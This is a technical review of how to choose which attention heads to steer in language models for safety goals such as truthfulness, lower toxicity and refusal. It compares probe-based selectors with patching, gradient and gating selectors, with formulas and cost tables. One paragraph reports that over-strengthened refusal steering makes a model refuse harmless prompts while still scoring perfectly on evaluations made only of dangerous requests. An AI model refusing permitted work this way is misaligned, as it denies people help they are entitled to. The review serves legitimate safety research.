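# Causal and correlational methods for choosing which attention heads to steer for safety

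## What it means to choose attention heads for a safety intervention

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes while generating text, without retraining it. Researchers have used it to make models more truthful, reduce toxic language and make models more or less likely to refuse requests. Some versions alter only a few of the model's attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens (words or pieces of words), so the user has to choose which ones. A correlational selector picks the heads whose recorded activity best predicts the unwanted behaviour. A causal selector picks the heads that, when changed, have the largest measured or estimated effect on the model's output. The evidence on whether causal selectors give better results is recent and uneven, though they seem the more natural choice because steering itself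 changes the heads.

### Attention heads and steering

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Part of what a layer adds comes from a multilayer perceptron, which works on each token separately. The rest comes from the attention heads, the only components that move information between tokens.

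A head takes a compressed copy of the stream, combines it with information from earlier tokens, and so produces its output vector, written z. A matrix Q, fixed once training ends, then converts z back to the full width of the stream. If x is the stream before the attention step and x′ the stream after it, then

x′ = x + Q₁z₁ + Q₂z₂ + …

with one term for each head in the layer. There are a lot of heads to choose from. DeepSeek-7B-Chat, a small model by current standards, has 30 layers of 32 heads, or 960 in all, and each z holds 128 numbers, according to *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026).

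Steering works by addition, because this design sums the outputs of its components. *LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) points out that a vector added by hand has the same form as the output of one more component, so later layers process it like any other contribution. The wider field is called representation engineering. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) divided it into reading and control. Reading means finding how a model's activations encode a concept such as honesty, and control means changing those activations to change what the model does. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 130 papers and found that simply adding a vector was the most popular form of control.

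The vector usually comes from contrastive pairs, which are matched examples that differ in the behaviour of interest. For refusal, *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) paired a request for instructions to plant a bomb with a request for instructions to plant a flower. The researcher runs both sides through the model, records the activations, and subtracts one side's average from the other's to get a difference-in-means vector. Closely matched pairs work better because the vector picks up every difference between the two sides. If the unsafe examples are also longer or ruder, the vector that the researcher later adds to the model will partly encode length or rudeness.

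Steering can act on a whole layer at once or on individual heads. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues prefer steering heads for behaviour that runs through a long answer, such as flattery or a style of writing, reasoning that heads spread information across tokens. Steering heads also changes less of the model, since a method that steers forty heads leaves the remaining hundreds as they were.

### Inference-Time Intervention

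Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for head-level steering in *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI). They studied LLaMA-7B, an early open model. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations could tell true answers from false ones more accurately than the model answered the same questions, by a gap of about 40%. ITI was an attempt to close that gap.

The contrastive data came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and several false answers. Li and colleagues paired each answer with its question, which gave 5,918 pairs labeled true or false. They ran every pair through the model and recorded the output z of every head at the last token.

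ITI then trains one linear probe per head. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in z by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is true. ITI uses four fifths of the data to train the probes and one fifth to validate them. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best one, for the 18th head of the 14th layer, reached 83.3% accuracy on the validation data. ITI ranks all heads by validation accuracy and keeps the top k. This ranking is the probe selector, and it is correlational because computing it doesn't involve changing anything in the model.

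Next comes the direction. Li and colleagues considered the probe's own weights and also the difference-in-means vector, which points from the average false activation to the average true one. The second worked better and they used it for their other experiments. (Wehner and colleagues describe ITI as steering along the probe weights, which is the variant that lost.) During generation, each selected head's output changes from z to

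z′ = z + α·σ·v

where v is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations along v, and α is the steering strength. The same shift happens at every new token until the answer is complete. Li and colleagues offered no theory for the best k or α. They tried a range of values on 81 of the benchmark's questions and settled on 48 heads and a strength of 15.

In the main result, ITI raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score is the product of truthfulness and informativeness, which matters because a model can always avoid falsehood by declining to comment. Truthfulness alone rose by about as much, from 32.7% to 66.6%. For Vicuna, another descendant of LLaMA, truthfulness rose from 55.6% to 88.6% but the combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%, so the steered answers were less informative on average. Li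 and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they increased the steering strength α, and past a certain point the combined score fell again. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged the answers, and a human check found that they slightly overrated truthfulness and slightly underrated informativeness.

Later work adopted ITI's selector as the standard baseline. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues use it to represent correlational selection in general, and Tallini and colleagues compare their own selector with it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, keep the probe ranking in a new method that changes only the steering direction. They defend the ranking by noting that probe accuracy on the training data agrees closely with accuracy on held-out data. This is good evidence that the probes read the concept reliably, but no evidence that steering those heads changes the output. Zou and colleagues had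 already warned that what works for reading a representation may not work for controlling it.

### Where, in which direction, and how hard

Every intervention of this kind involves choosing which heads to steer, in which direction, and how strongly. The selection method determines the heads, and the method for constructing the vector determines the direction. The overall strength depends on both the steering coefficient α and the number of heads k, because small changes to many heads can add up to more than large changes to a few.

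Li and colleagues varied some of these separately on LLaMA-7B, whose combined score without steering was 30.5%. With the place chosen as before, they tried several directions and tuned α for each. Random directions gave 31.2%, the probe weights 34.8% and the difference in means 42.3%. They also kept the direction and changed the place. Steering every head gave 35.4%, and steering the individual numbers with the largest probe weights, anywhere in the network, gave 39.2%. Steering the top whole heads did better than both, at 42.3%. But the experiment that made the probe selector famous did not compare probe accuracy with any other way of ranking whole heads.

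A fair test of two selectors changes the heads but keeps k, the prompts, the judge and the formula for the vector the same. The vectors themselves will differ, since each head has its own z and therefore its own v. Strength is harder to equalize. The same α may not steer equally strongly, because some heads have larger vectors than others and some have more weight in the stream. Experimenters can compare selectors at one common strength, at the best strength for each, or on average over a grid of strengths, and these comparisons may disagree. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used the third approach. They crossed five ways of choosing heads with three ways of steering them, ten strengths and twelve values of k, on three models and three tasks, for a total of 16,200 settings.

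Many published comparisons are less controlled than this. Tallini and colleagues gave ITI the same number of heads as their own method, LocUS, which picks heads whose outputs line up with words related to the target property. But LocUS also confines the steering vector to those word-related directions and rescales the strength, while ITI ran at the strengths from its original publication. Tallini and colleagues attribute LocUS's advantage over ITI to how it selects heads. They argue that a probe finds heads from which a property can be detected, while LocUS finds heads that write it into the output. That may well be right, but their comparison with ITI cannot show it, because the heads, the steering direction and the strength all differed between the two methods.

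The same caution applies when steering fails. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports an ITI-style experiment in which the best probe on a Llama model reached 0.785 accuracy, but steering the selected heads produced no gain. The heads may have been the wrong ones, but a poor direction or a badly chosen strength would have given the same result.

Selecting heads also assumes that individual heads carry a usable signal about the target behavior. *CORAL* looked for heads that carry information about calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its correctness. Its probes were small neural networks, which are more flexible than linear probes, but no head explained as much as 10% of the variation, and only 82 of the 960 explained more than 5%. Signals this weak provide little basis for ranking heads by probe results.

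### Why the choice matters for safety

The most obvious risk is that the harmful behaviour remains. When Tallini and colleagues tested ITI on prompts designed to provoke toxic answers, the toxicity rate fell from 0.237 to 0.102 on Mistral-7B, but rose from 0.241 to 0.332 on DeepSeek-7B and from 0.132 to 0.145 on Llama-8B. Whatever the cause, a developer who had checked only probe accuracy before deployment would have had no warning of these increases.

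Steering can also damage a model's existing abilities. Wang and colleagues argue that steering heads whose probes perform at chance adds noise, which makes the model less useful without changing the target behaviour. They give this as a reason for being selective but do not test it directly. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) provides some support: steering a random half of the heads worked substantially worse than steering selected ones, and the rate of collapsed outputs rose about seventeenfold. Steering selected heads can also do harm. In Tallini and colleagues' experiments on film-review sentiment, ITI lowered Llama-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, from 0.649 to 0.614.

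Steering can also make a model too cautious. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, note that strengthening a model's refusal direction is known to make it refuse every prompt, including harmless ones. Such a model would get a perfect score on an evaluation that contained only dangerous requests. Their benchmark, which covers nine areas of safety-relevant behaviour, also revealed stranger side effects. For instance, steering against hallucination shifted which political opinions models agreed with, to the left in some cases and to the right in others. Siu and colleagues steered at the level of layers, so their results don't show whether a well-chosen set of heads would have avoided the problem. But the results give strong reason to judge a selector on fluency, correctness and willingness to help as well as on the target behaviour, and a selector that does better than others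 on one of these measures can do worse on another.

### Three claims about causal selection

The statement that causal selection is better can mean several things, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

The existence claim is that, for at least one model, behaviour and measure, steering the heads picked by a causal method gives a better result than steering the same number of heads picked by a correlational method. One sound experiment is enough to establish this, and worse results in other settings would not refute it.

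The average claim is that causal selection outperforms correlational selection on average over a stated range of models and tasks. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues offer evidence of this type. Two of their three causal scores have a higher average than ITI's probes, though they do not win in every combination. An average can hide many losses, and it depends on which models, tasks and steering strengths it includes and how they are weighted.

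The reliability claim is that a developer with an untested model and an unstudied behaviour can choose causal selection and expect it to do better than correlational selection. This is the most useful claim in practice because it would spare the developer from running the full comparison. It is also the most vulnerable to counterexamples. Supporting it requires either wins that recur across models, behaviours and judges that the method's inventors did not choose, or a theory good enough to predict the exceptions. A few well-run studies in which correlational selection wins would seriously weaken it, even though causal selection might still do better on average.

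## How each selector scores a head

Every selector gives each head a number, and the user then steers the k heads with the highest numbers. One set of symbols covers all of them. Take a contrastive pair made of an original prompt, which the model answers unsafely, and a contrast prompt, which it answers safely. Let z be a head's output on the original prompt and z* the same head's output on the contrast prompt. The behaviour measure is

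M = log P(safe answer) − log P(unsafe answer)

where both probabilities are those the model assigns after reading the original prompt. M(a) stands for the value of M when the experimenter sets this one head's output to a and lets the later layers recompute. M(z) is therefore the value for the untouched model, and a − z is the displacement, meaning how far and in which direction the experimenter moved the head.

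M compares two answers written in advance, so scoring a head doesn't require generating or judging new text. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues use whole answers of about 128 tokens, while many other experiments compare only two candidates for the next token. In both cases M measures only the model's preference between the two, so a head that raises M may not change the model's most likely answer.

### Scores from recorded activations

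The probe selector, as in ITI, ranks heads by the validation accuracy of their linear probes. Each probe estimates P(safe) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·z + b)), with learned weights w and b. The score does not use M. The method needs labelled examples and one forward pass (one ordinary run of the model) for each. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that fitting the probes afterwards took about 27 seconds for a model with 1,024 heads.

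A probe may read information from a head even if steering that head would not control the model's behavior. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin et al., 2025) points out two other problems with probes. A probe that is too simple can miss information the head carries, and one that is too flexible can learn accidental patterns in the training data.

A cheaper screen needs no classifier. It compares the length of a head's output vector on the two prompts and averages the gap over pairs:

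score = average of | ‖z*‖ − ‖z‖ |

Comparing vector lengths takes two forward passes per prompt pair and no training, but it ignores direction. If a head's output vectors for the unsafe and safe prompts are equally long but point in opposite directions, the head scores zero, even though a linear probe would separate the two cases perfectly. The method also gives high scores to heads that respond strongly to irrelevant differences between the prompts, such as one being longer.

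### Knockout and activation patching

The direct way to find out what a head does is to change it and rerun the model. A knockout sets the head's output to zero:

knockout effect = M(0) − M(z)

A positive value means that removing the head makes the safe answer relatively more likely. The method uses only the two answers, without a contrast prompt. For each example, it requires one forward pass per head, plus one for the unmodified model.

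Knockout has two weaknesses as a guide to steering. First, the head may never output zero in normal use, so later layers receive an input unlike anything from training, and M can change because the computation broke down. Second, knockout measures only what the head contributes on the given prompt. Deleting a head that could produce a refusal but is inactive on that prompt changes little, so the head gets a low score even though it might be an excellent place to add a refusal vector.

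Activation patching replaces z with the value the same head takes on the contrast prompt:

patching effect = M(z*) − M(z)

This tests a displacement of z* − z, which the model produces on real inputs. Averaged over all pairs, that displacement is the difference-in-means vector, so the experiment is much closer to the later steering than a knockout is. It also needs more data, because each original prompt must have a matched partner. Nam and colleagues point out that such partners are hard to find for open-ended tasks such as mathematics, where two problems may share almost no structure.

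Sankaranarayanan and colleagues leave out the subtraction of M(z) in both formulas, which doesn't affect the ranking because M(z) is the same for every head. They rank by signed score, so a head ranks high only if patching it moves the model toward the wanted answer.

Activation patching takes more computation as the number of heads grows. With 960 heads and 50 pairs, it takes 48,000 patched runs, plus 100 runs to record the ordinary activations. That is a lot, but feasible for a model of a few billion parameters. Patching becomes impractical when researchers study smaller parts, such as individual neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion separate neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

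### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. A backward pass, the calculation used in training to find how a small change in each internal number would change the output, gives the gradient of M with respect to every head's output. Multiplying a head's gradient by the planned displacement gives a straight-line estimate of the patching effect:

estimated effect = ∇M(z) · (z* − z)

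For each pair, two forward passes record z and z*, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every head. The same 50 pairs need 100 forward and 50 backward passes instead of more than 48,000 runs.

The order of subtraction determines the sign of the score. Kramár and colleagues subtract the old value from the new one, as above. The formula printed by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues does the reverse, subtracting the contrast activation from the original activation. Suppose a head's output is a single number, M rises by 2 for each unit of it, z = 1 and z* = 4. Patching raises M by 6. The first formula gives 2 × 3 = 6, but the second gives 2 × (−3) = −6. A developer who copied the second formula and took the highest scores would steer the heads where patching most reduces the wanted behaviour. The error is probably only in the printed formula, because Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' attribution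 scores selected heads about as well as their activation patching scores did.

The user also has to decide whether to keep the sign of the effect. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value for each pair before averaging, so that positive and negative effects on different pairs cannot cancel out. That suits their aim of finding every component that matters, but it can be a mistake for steering, because adding the difference-in-means vector to a head with a large negative effect pushes M the wrong way. For example, when Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests, the attention head with the largest effect scored −0.33, so a ranking by absolute value would have put it near the top even though it was working against refusal.

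A related score, gradient times activation, multiplies the gradient by the head's current output to give ∇M(z) · z. A knockout moves the head's output from z to 0, a change of −z, so the straight-line formula used in attribution patching estimates the knockout effect as −∇M(z) · z. Gradient times activation is this estimate with the sign reversed, so a high score means that removing the head should lower M. It needs one forward and one backward pass per example and no contrast prompt. Like the knockout, it misses heads whose current output is small. It also adds the error of the straight-line estimate, which is often larger here than in attribution patching because removing a head's whole output is usually a bigger change than swapping in its output from a closely matched prompt.

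### How far the gradient can be trusted

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but patching makes a larger change. Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching's estimates with exact patching and found two common ways the estimates miss important components.

One cause of error is saturation. An attention head divides its attention among earlier tokens using a function called softmax. Once nearly all the attention goes to one token, a slight change to the softmax's inputs barely changes the attention, so the gradient is close to zero even where a large change would redirect the attention completely. The worst misses were among queries and keys, the vectors a head uses to compute its attention. Kramár and colleagues correct these scores by recomputing the attention exactly, which takes less compute than two forward passes. But the selectors compared here score z, which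 a head produces after its own softmax, so this correction doesn't change their scores. Saturation can still distort the score of z through the softmax of later heads.

The other failure, cancellation, does affect z. A head can influence M both directly and indirectly, through later layers that read its output. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of +1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the head appears a tenth as important as it is. Kramár and colleagues found real cases of cancellation, including one component whose direct effect was about twelve times its total effect. Their remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, repeats the estimate, and averages the absolute values. It needs one additional backward pass per layer, or 30 per pair in a 30-layer model. Averaging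 absolute values also discards the sign, which a steering user needs.

More recent work has tried to predict the size of the error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write δ for the displacement and split the true effect into three parts:

M(z + δ) − M(z) = ∇M(z)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, so the second term measures how much M curves along the displacement. Zhang and Wang then define a reliability score as the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the estimate:

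R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M(z)·δ|)

The estimate is usually sound when R is far below 1, but its magnitude and sign are in doubt when R is near 1 or above. For example, if the estimate is +1.0 and the curvature term is −1.5, R is 1.5 and the true effect is about −0.5, so attribution patching would select a head that makes the behaviour worse.

Zhang and Wang found that this curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network's response to the change, rather than from the head's own non-linear parts. In tests on neurons in three model families, the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Adding the true curvature term works better, and a version that divides the displacement into five steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

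For a single component, the correction takes about one forward and two backward passes. Using R to flag a doubtful head takes as much compute as a one-step correction, because R contains the same curvature term. Exact activation patching of one head takes one forward pass. Unless several heads can share the correction's computation, a developer with a short list of doubtful heads would do better to patch them.

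Screening followed by exact patching is common practice. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking components by estimated effect, then patching them exactly from the top down. Nguyen and colleagues did this for refusal on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They patched whole layers to find the five layers with the largest effects, used attribution patching to shortlist five heads, and patched those heads exactly before steering them. Exact patching removes heads that the estimate overrated, but it cannot recover heads that the estimate missed, because they never reach the list. To check for missed heads, Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

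### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution is cheaper still because it follows only one path. A head writes Qz into the residual stream, and the model's last step compares the stream with a stored vector for each possible next token to get that token's logit, its score before conversion to a probability. If u is the vector for the first token of the safe answer minus the vector for the first token of the unsafe one, the head's direct contribution to the safe answer is

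score = u · Qz

or u · Q(z* − z) for the change between the two prompts. One forward pass per prompt gives the score for every head, with no gradients and no interventions. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* divides the score further, by which part of the prompt each contribution came from. It then edits the heads in which the user's conflicting instruction contributes more to the predicted token than the system's instruction. The selection is fresh for each prompt, so there is no fixed k.

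The shortcut leaves out every indirect effect. A head that detects a dangerous request and passes this information to later heads may write almost nothing along u and so score near zero, even though the refusal depends on it. The shortcut also ignores the normalisation step before the final comparison. It covers only the next token, which is a serious limitation for behaviours such as insecure code or flattery that may not show in the first word.

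*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) proves that if the direct contributions of a set of heads differ from the true effect of intervening on them by at most ε, then scores built on those contributions have an error of at most the same order. The paper states that nothing in the architecture guarantees a small ε, so anyone relying on the bound still has to intervene to estimate ε. It uses direct attribution only as a generous first filter, keeping 192 of the 384 heads in Pythia-410M, a small open model, for tests by intervention.

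### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

*CausalDetox* offers a selector with a causal definition and no interventions. The definition goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To state it, reduce a head's output to a yes-or-no feature Z, which is 1 when the head shows the pattern linked to toxicity, and let Y be 1 when the text is toxic. Write Y(Z=0) for the value that Y would take if someone set Z to 0. Then:

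- Probability of necessity: PN = P( Y(Z=0) = 0, given Z = 1 and Y = 1 ). Among toxic cases with the feature present, this is the share that would not be toxic without it.
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P( Y(Z=1) = 1, given Z = 0 and Y = 0 ). Among harmless cases without the feature, this is the share that would become toxic with it.
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P( Y(Z=0) = 0 and Y(Z=1) = 1 ). This is the share of all cases in which toxicity would come and go with the feature.

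*Seeking the Sufficiency and Necessity Causal Features in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2024) gives the equation that joins them:

PNS = PN · P(Z=1, Y=1) + PS · P(Z=0, Y=0)

Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, proposed PNS as a test of whether a learned feature is efficient and free of spurious associations. A feature that merely accompanies toxicity should fail this test, because changing the feature would not remove the toxicity.

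PNS is hard to estimate because it refers to two outcomes for the same case, and ordinary data show only one. For example, a patient who took a drug cannot also be observed not taking it. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) cites Pearl's examples, which show that even a fully specified probabilistic causal model may determine PN and PS only to within a range. According to *Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution* (2024), critics have called such ranges too wide to be useful. Inferring the effects of an intervention from recorded data requires a further assumption, usually exogeneity. Exogeneity holds when the rate of toxicity among cases that happen to have Z = 1 equals the rate that would follow from setting Z to 1 in every case. Hidden common causes violate this assumption. If an insulting topic both activates a head and makes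 toxicity more likely, the head will look influential even if it has no effect on toxicity.

*CausalDetox* uses a lower bound on log PNS that Wang and Jordan derived. It handles hidden common causes with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run labelled toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and record every head's output.
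2. Train the autoencoder on these outputs and keep its compressed summary of each sentence, a list c of 32 numbers. The summary stands in for shared influences such as topic and style.
3. For each head, fit a linear regression that predicts the label from z and c, with weights β for z, weights γ for c, and noise variance σ².
4. Score the head by

score = (1/2σ²) · Σ [ s² + 2st ]

where the sum runs over sentences, s = β·(z − average z) is the head's part of the prediction, and t = γ·(c − average c) is the part due to the summary.

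This selector is a linear probe with a different measure of fit and an adjustment for c. The bracket equals (s + t)² − t², so the score measures how much the prediction varies with the head included, beyond the variation due to c, relative to the noise. If c is removed, the heads are ranked by R², the share of variation in the label that a linear regression on z explains. The printed expression can still serve as a ranking score, but it cannot be the value of log PNS, because it is never negative when c is removed and the logarithm of a probability is never positive.

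The score is therefore causal only if the adjustment works, which requires c to capture everything that affects both the head and the label. The autoencoder can detect only influences that leave a trace in the recorded activations. It also builds c from the heads' own outputs, so c may absorb part of the signal that the score should credit to a head. Wang, Chen and colleagues do not claim full causal identification, and they warn that the selected heads may differ from the true causal ones if the autoencoder misses a common cause.

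A deeper problem is that Y, the label in the paired data, describes a sentence that the model reads, so changing a head's output could not change it. A developer wants to know whether the change would alter the text that the model writes. *CausalDetox* justifies the bound by saying that counterfactuals are infeasible to observe. This is true of patients but much less true of language models, because an experimenter can run the same prompt twice with different values for one head, as activation patching does. The score may still pick good heads, but the evidence for that has to come from steering experiments, not from the definition of PNS. *CausalDetox* does report less toxicity with its heads than with the probe selector's.

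The method scored 1,024 heads in about 6 seconds, compared with 27 for the probes. Wang, Chen and colleagues call this a sevenfold speed-up, but the two times give a factor of about 4.5. The difference hardly matters in practice, because recording the activations took about an hour of GPU time.

### Selectors that optimise the final behaviour

The selectors above mostly score heads one at a time and then steer the top k together. Because heads interact, the k highest-scoring heads may not be the best set. Two heads may do the same job, so that the second adds little, or a head may matter only when another is active. A third family of selectors uses optimisation to search for the set that gives the best final behaviour.

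Causal head gating, from Nam and colleagues, is a clear example, although its purpose is to explain models and not to steer them. It multiplies each head's output by a gate G between 0 and 1, so that z becomes G·z. The model's own weights stay frozen, and gradient descent adjusts all the gates together to minimise

loss = −Σ log P(target text) − λ · Σ g(G)

where g is a function that increases with G. The first sum rewards gates that help the model produce the target text, which in a safety application could be a set of safe answers. Many heads make no difference to that text, however, and their gates could end up anywhere. The second sum settles them. A positive λ pushes undecided gates toward 1, and a negative λ pushes them toward 0.

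Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with λ = 0 and then fit them twice more from that starting point, once with each sign. This gives two values for each head, G⁺ and G⁻, from which they calculate three scores:

- Facilitating: G⁻. The gate stays open despite pressure to close.
- Interfering: 1 − G⁺. The gate stays closed despite pressure to open.
- Irrelevant: G⁺ · (1 − G⁻). The gate follows whichever pressure is applied.

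One passage of the paper swaps G⁺ and G⁻ in the last formula, but only the version above matches the definition. The method needs no contrastive pairs and has one adjustable number per head, so fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. Each training step consists of a forward and a backward pass.

The method partly or completely knocks out each head while every other gate is also changing. This accounts for interactions between heads, but it makes a head's score depend on which solution the optimiser finds. Nam and colleagues fitted gates for four Llama 3 models on mathematics, syntax and common-sense questions, with ten random seeds each. Across all tasks, 84% of heads counted as facilitating or interfering in at least one seed. No more than 1.5% were facilitating in every seed on syntax, compared with 18% to 38% on mathematics. They conclude that the models contain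 several overlapping sets of heads, each able to do the task. A learned selection can therefore work well without being the only good one, and two runs may give a developer quite different lists.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen optimise without gradients, building a set one head at a time by adding whichever head most improves a joint score. The score weights equally how much of the behaviour disappears when they zero the set and how closely patching the set reproduces the behaviour. Searching 48 candidates for a set of 12 means testing about 510 sets. In their experiments on how Pythia-410M responds to counts of symbols, one head was enough to remove 91% of the effect for one ordering of the symbols, but for another ordering, twelve heads removed only 66%.

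The most direct approach is to steer with each candidate head and keep the ones that work. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* describes PASTA, an earlier method that redirects attention, as testing every head this way on a validation set, up to 1,024 heads in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Causal head gating could also be adapted so that its gates multiply the steering vector instead of the head's output, which would let the optimiser learn where steering helps. These selectors test the same displacement that the developer will use, but they need examples of the wanted behaviour during selection and can overfit to those examples or to the measure used for scoring.

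### Costs and errors side by side

The table gives the compute needed for one contrastive pair in a model with N heads, unless noted otherwise. A run that scores both answers counts as one pass.

| Selector | Intervenes on the model? | Displacement tested | Passes | Main known error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | No | None | 1 forward per labelled example, then N small classifiers | Finds information that later layers may not use |
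| Change in output norm | No | None | 2 forward | Misses changes of direction; rewards irrelevant activity |
| Knockout | Yes | z to 0 | N + 1 forward | Unnatural input to later layers; misses quiet heads |
| Activation patching | Yes | z to z* | N + 2 forward | Depends on well-matched pairs; tests heads singly |
| Attribution patching | No, estimates it | z to z*, by straight line | 2 forward, 1 backward | Wrong size or sign when M curves; misses heads through cancellation |
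| Gradient times activation | No, estimates it | z to 0, by straight line, sign reversed | 1 forward, 1 backward | Errors of knockout and of the straight line |
| Direct logit attribution | No | None; counts the direct path only | 1 forward per prompt | Misses effects through later layers and later tokens |
| PNS lower bound | No | None; infers one from recorded data | 1 forward per labelled example, then an autoencoder and N regressions | Fails if the autoencoder misses a common cause |
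| Causal head gating | Yes | z to G·z, all heads together | 1 forward and 1 backward per training step, in three fits | Selected heads vary with the random seed |
| Joint search over sets | Yes | z to 0 and z to average z*, for a whole set | Several forward per set, hundreds of sets | Expensive; may miss the best set |

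## What theory predicts about the two kinds of selector

Basic calculus shows when a causal score should predict the effect of weak steering, and where it should fail. The derivation and numerical examples below follow from standard definitions and don't come from a published paper.

### The effect of a small push

Suppose a developer adds the vector αv to a head whose output is z. When α is small, M changes along nearly a straight line:

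M(z + αv) − M(z) ≈ α ∇M(z) · v

The effect is the gradient times the vector times the strength. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) defines the attribution score the same way, as the rate at which M changes when a component's output begins to shift toward its value on the contrast prompt. So for a single pair, attribution patching gives the initial effect of steering exactly. It is an approximation only when used to predict the effect of a full patch.

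A steering vector has to serve every prompt, however. Write g for the gradient on one prompt and δ for z* − z on the same pair. The difference-in-means vector v is the average δ, so steering changes M by (average g) · v per unit of strength, averaged over prompts. The mean attribution score is the average of g · δ, and

average of (g · δ) = (average g) · v + covariance of g and δ

with the covariance summed over the numbers in the head's output. If the gradient is the same on every prompt, the covariance is zero and the mean score equals the initial effect of steering. Otherwise the two can differ a lot. Suppose z is a single number and there are two prompts, with g = 2 and δ = 0.6 on the first and zero for both on the second. The mean score is 0.6. But the average gradient is 1 and the steering vector is 0.3, so steering achieves only 0.3. Patching moves the head only on the prompt where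 moving it helps, while the fixed vector pushes equally on both.

Gradients probably do vary this much. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) estimated the direction that best promotes a concept, such as expressions of trust, separately for different prompts. Across 50 concepts and four models, the directions for one concept were nearly unrelated in early layers, and in most models their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) stayed below 0.2 in later layers. They worked on the residual stream, so the figures may not carry over to individual heads. Either way, averaging the gradients before multiplying by v avoids the problem and needs no extra passes.

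Probe accuracy has no gradient in it at all. If a head's outputs for the safe and unsafe classes form two equally common, bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, the best linear probe reaches

accuracy = Φ( ½ √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v) )

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise within each class and Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability under the normal curve. For a head whose output is a single number, this reduces to Φ(gap / 2s), where gap is the distance between the class means and s is the standard deviation of the noise. Accuracy depends on class separation relative to noise and on nothing that happens after the head. To see how little this guarantees, take any head and replace its matrix Q, which converts z into the head's contribution to the stream, with zeros. On any given text z is unchanged, so the probe is as accurate as before, but no vector added to z can affect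 the output.

Pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller, is a close parallel. In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) multiplied units' outputs by constants and divided their outgoing weights by the same constants, which leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Selecting the units with the most variable activations then produced sets that overlapped little more than random ones, while selecting by a score that includes the outgoing weights produced the same set every time. Attention heads can be rescaled in the same way. Rescaling changes their ranking by output norm but does not change gradient times displacement, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the displacement grows. Probe accuracy is also unchanged, but only because it does not depend on the outgoing weights.

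Shafran and Geva's results on directions suggest that the omission matters in practice. They split the first-order effect on a concept into three factors. Capacity is how strongly the output responds to movement along the vector, responsiveness is how much room the prompt leaves for the concept's words to become more likely, and alignment is whether the output moves toward those words or toward others. Probe training does not optimize for any of these. When they restricted probes to high-capacity directions, median steering scores rose by 17% on Llama and 118% on Gemma, often to about the level of difference-in-means vectors, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

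### Three heads

A small example shows how much the selectors' results can differ. Each head below outputs a single number, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 in each class. At α = 1, the steering vector is the full gap between the class means, and the knockout starts from the unsafe mean. M is linear in this example, so attribution patching and exact patching both give the steering effect.

| Head | Unsafe mean | Safe mean | Gradient | Probe accuracy | Steering effect | Knockout effect |
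|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| B | −0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 2.95 | 3.05 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.1 | −2.95 |

The probe selects head A because A's two classes barely overlap. Attribution patching selects head B. B's classes overlap heavily, but a unit change in its output has a hundred times the effect of a unit change in A's, so steering B has twenty times the effect of steering A.

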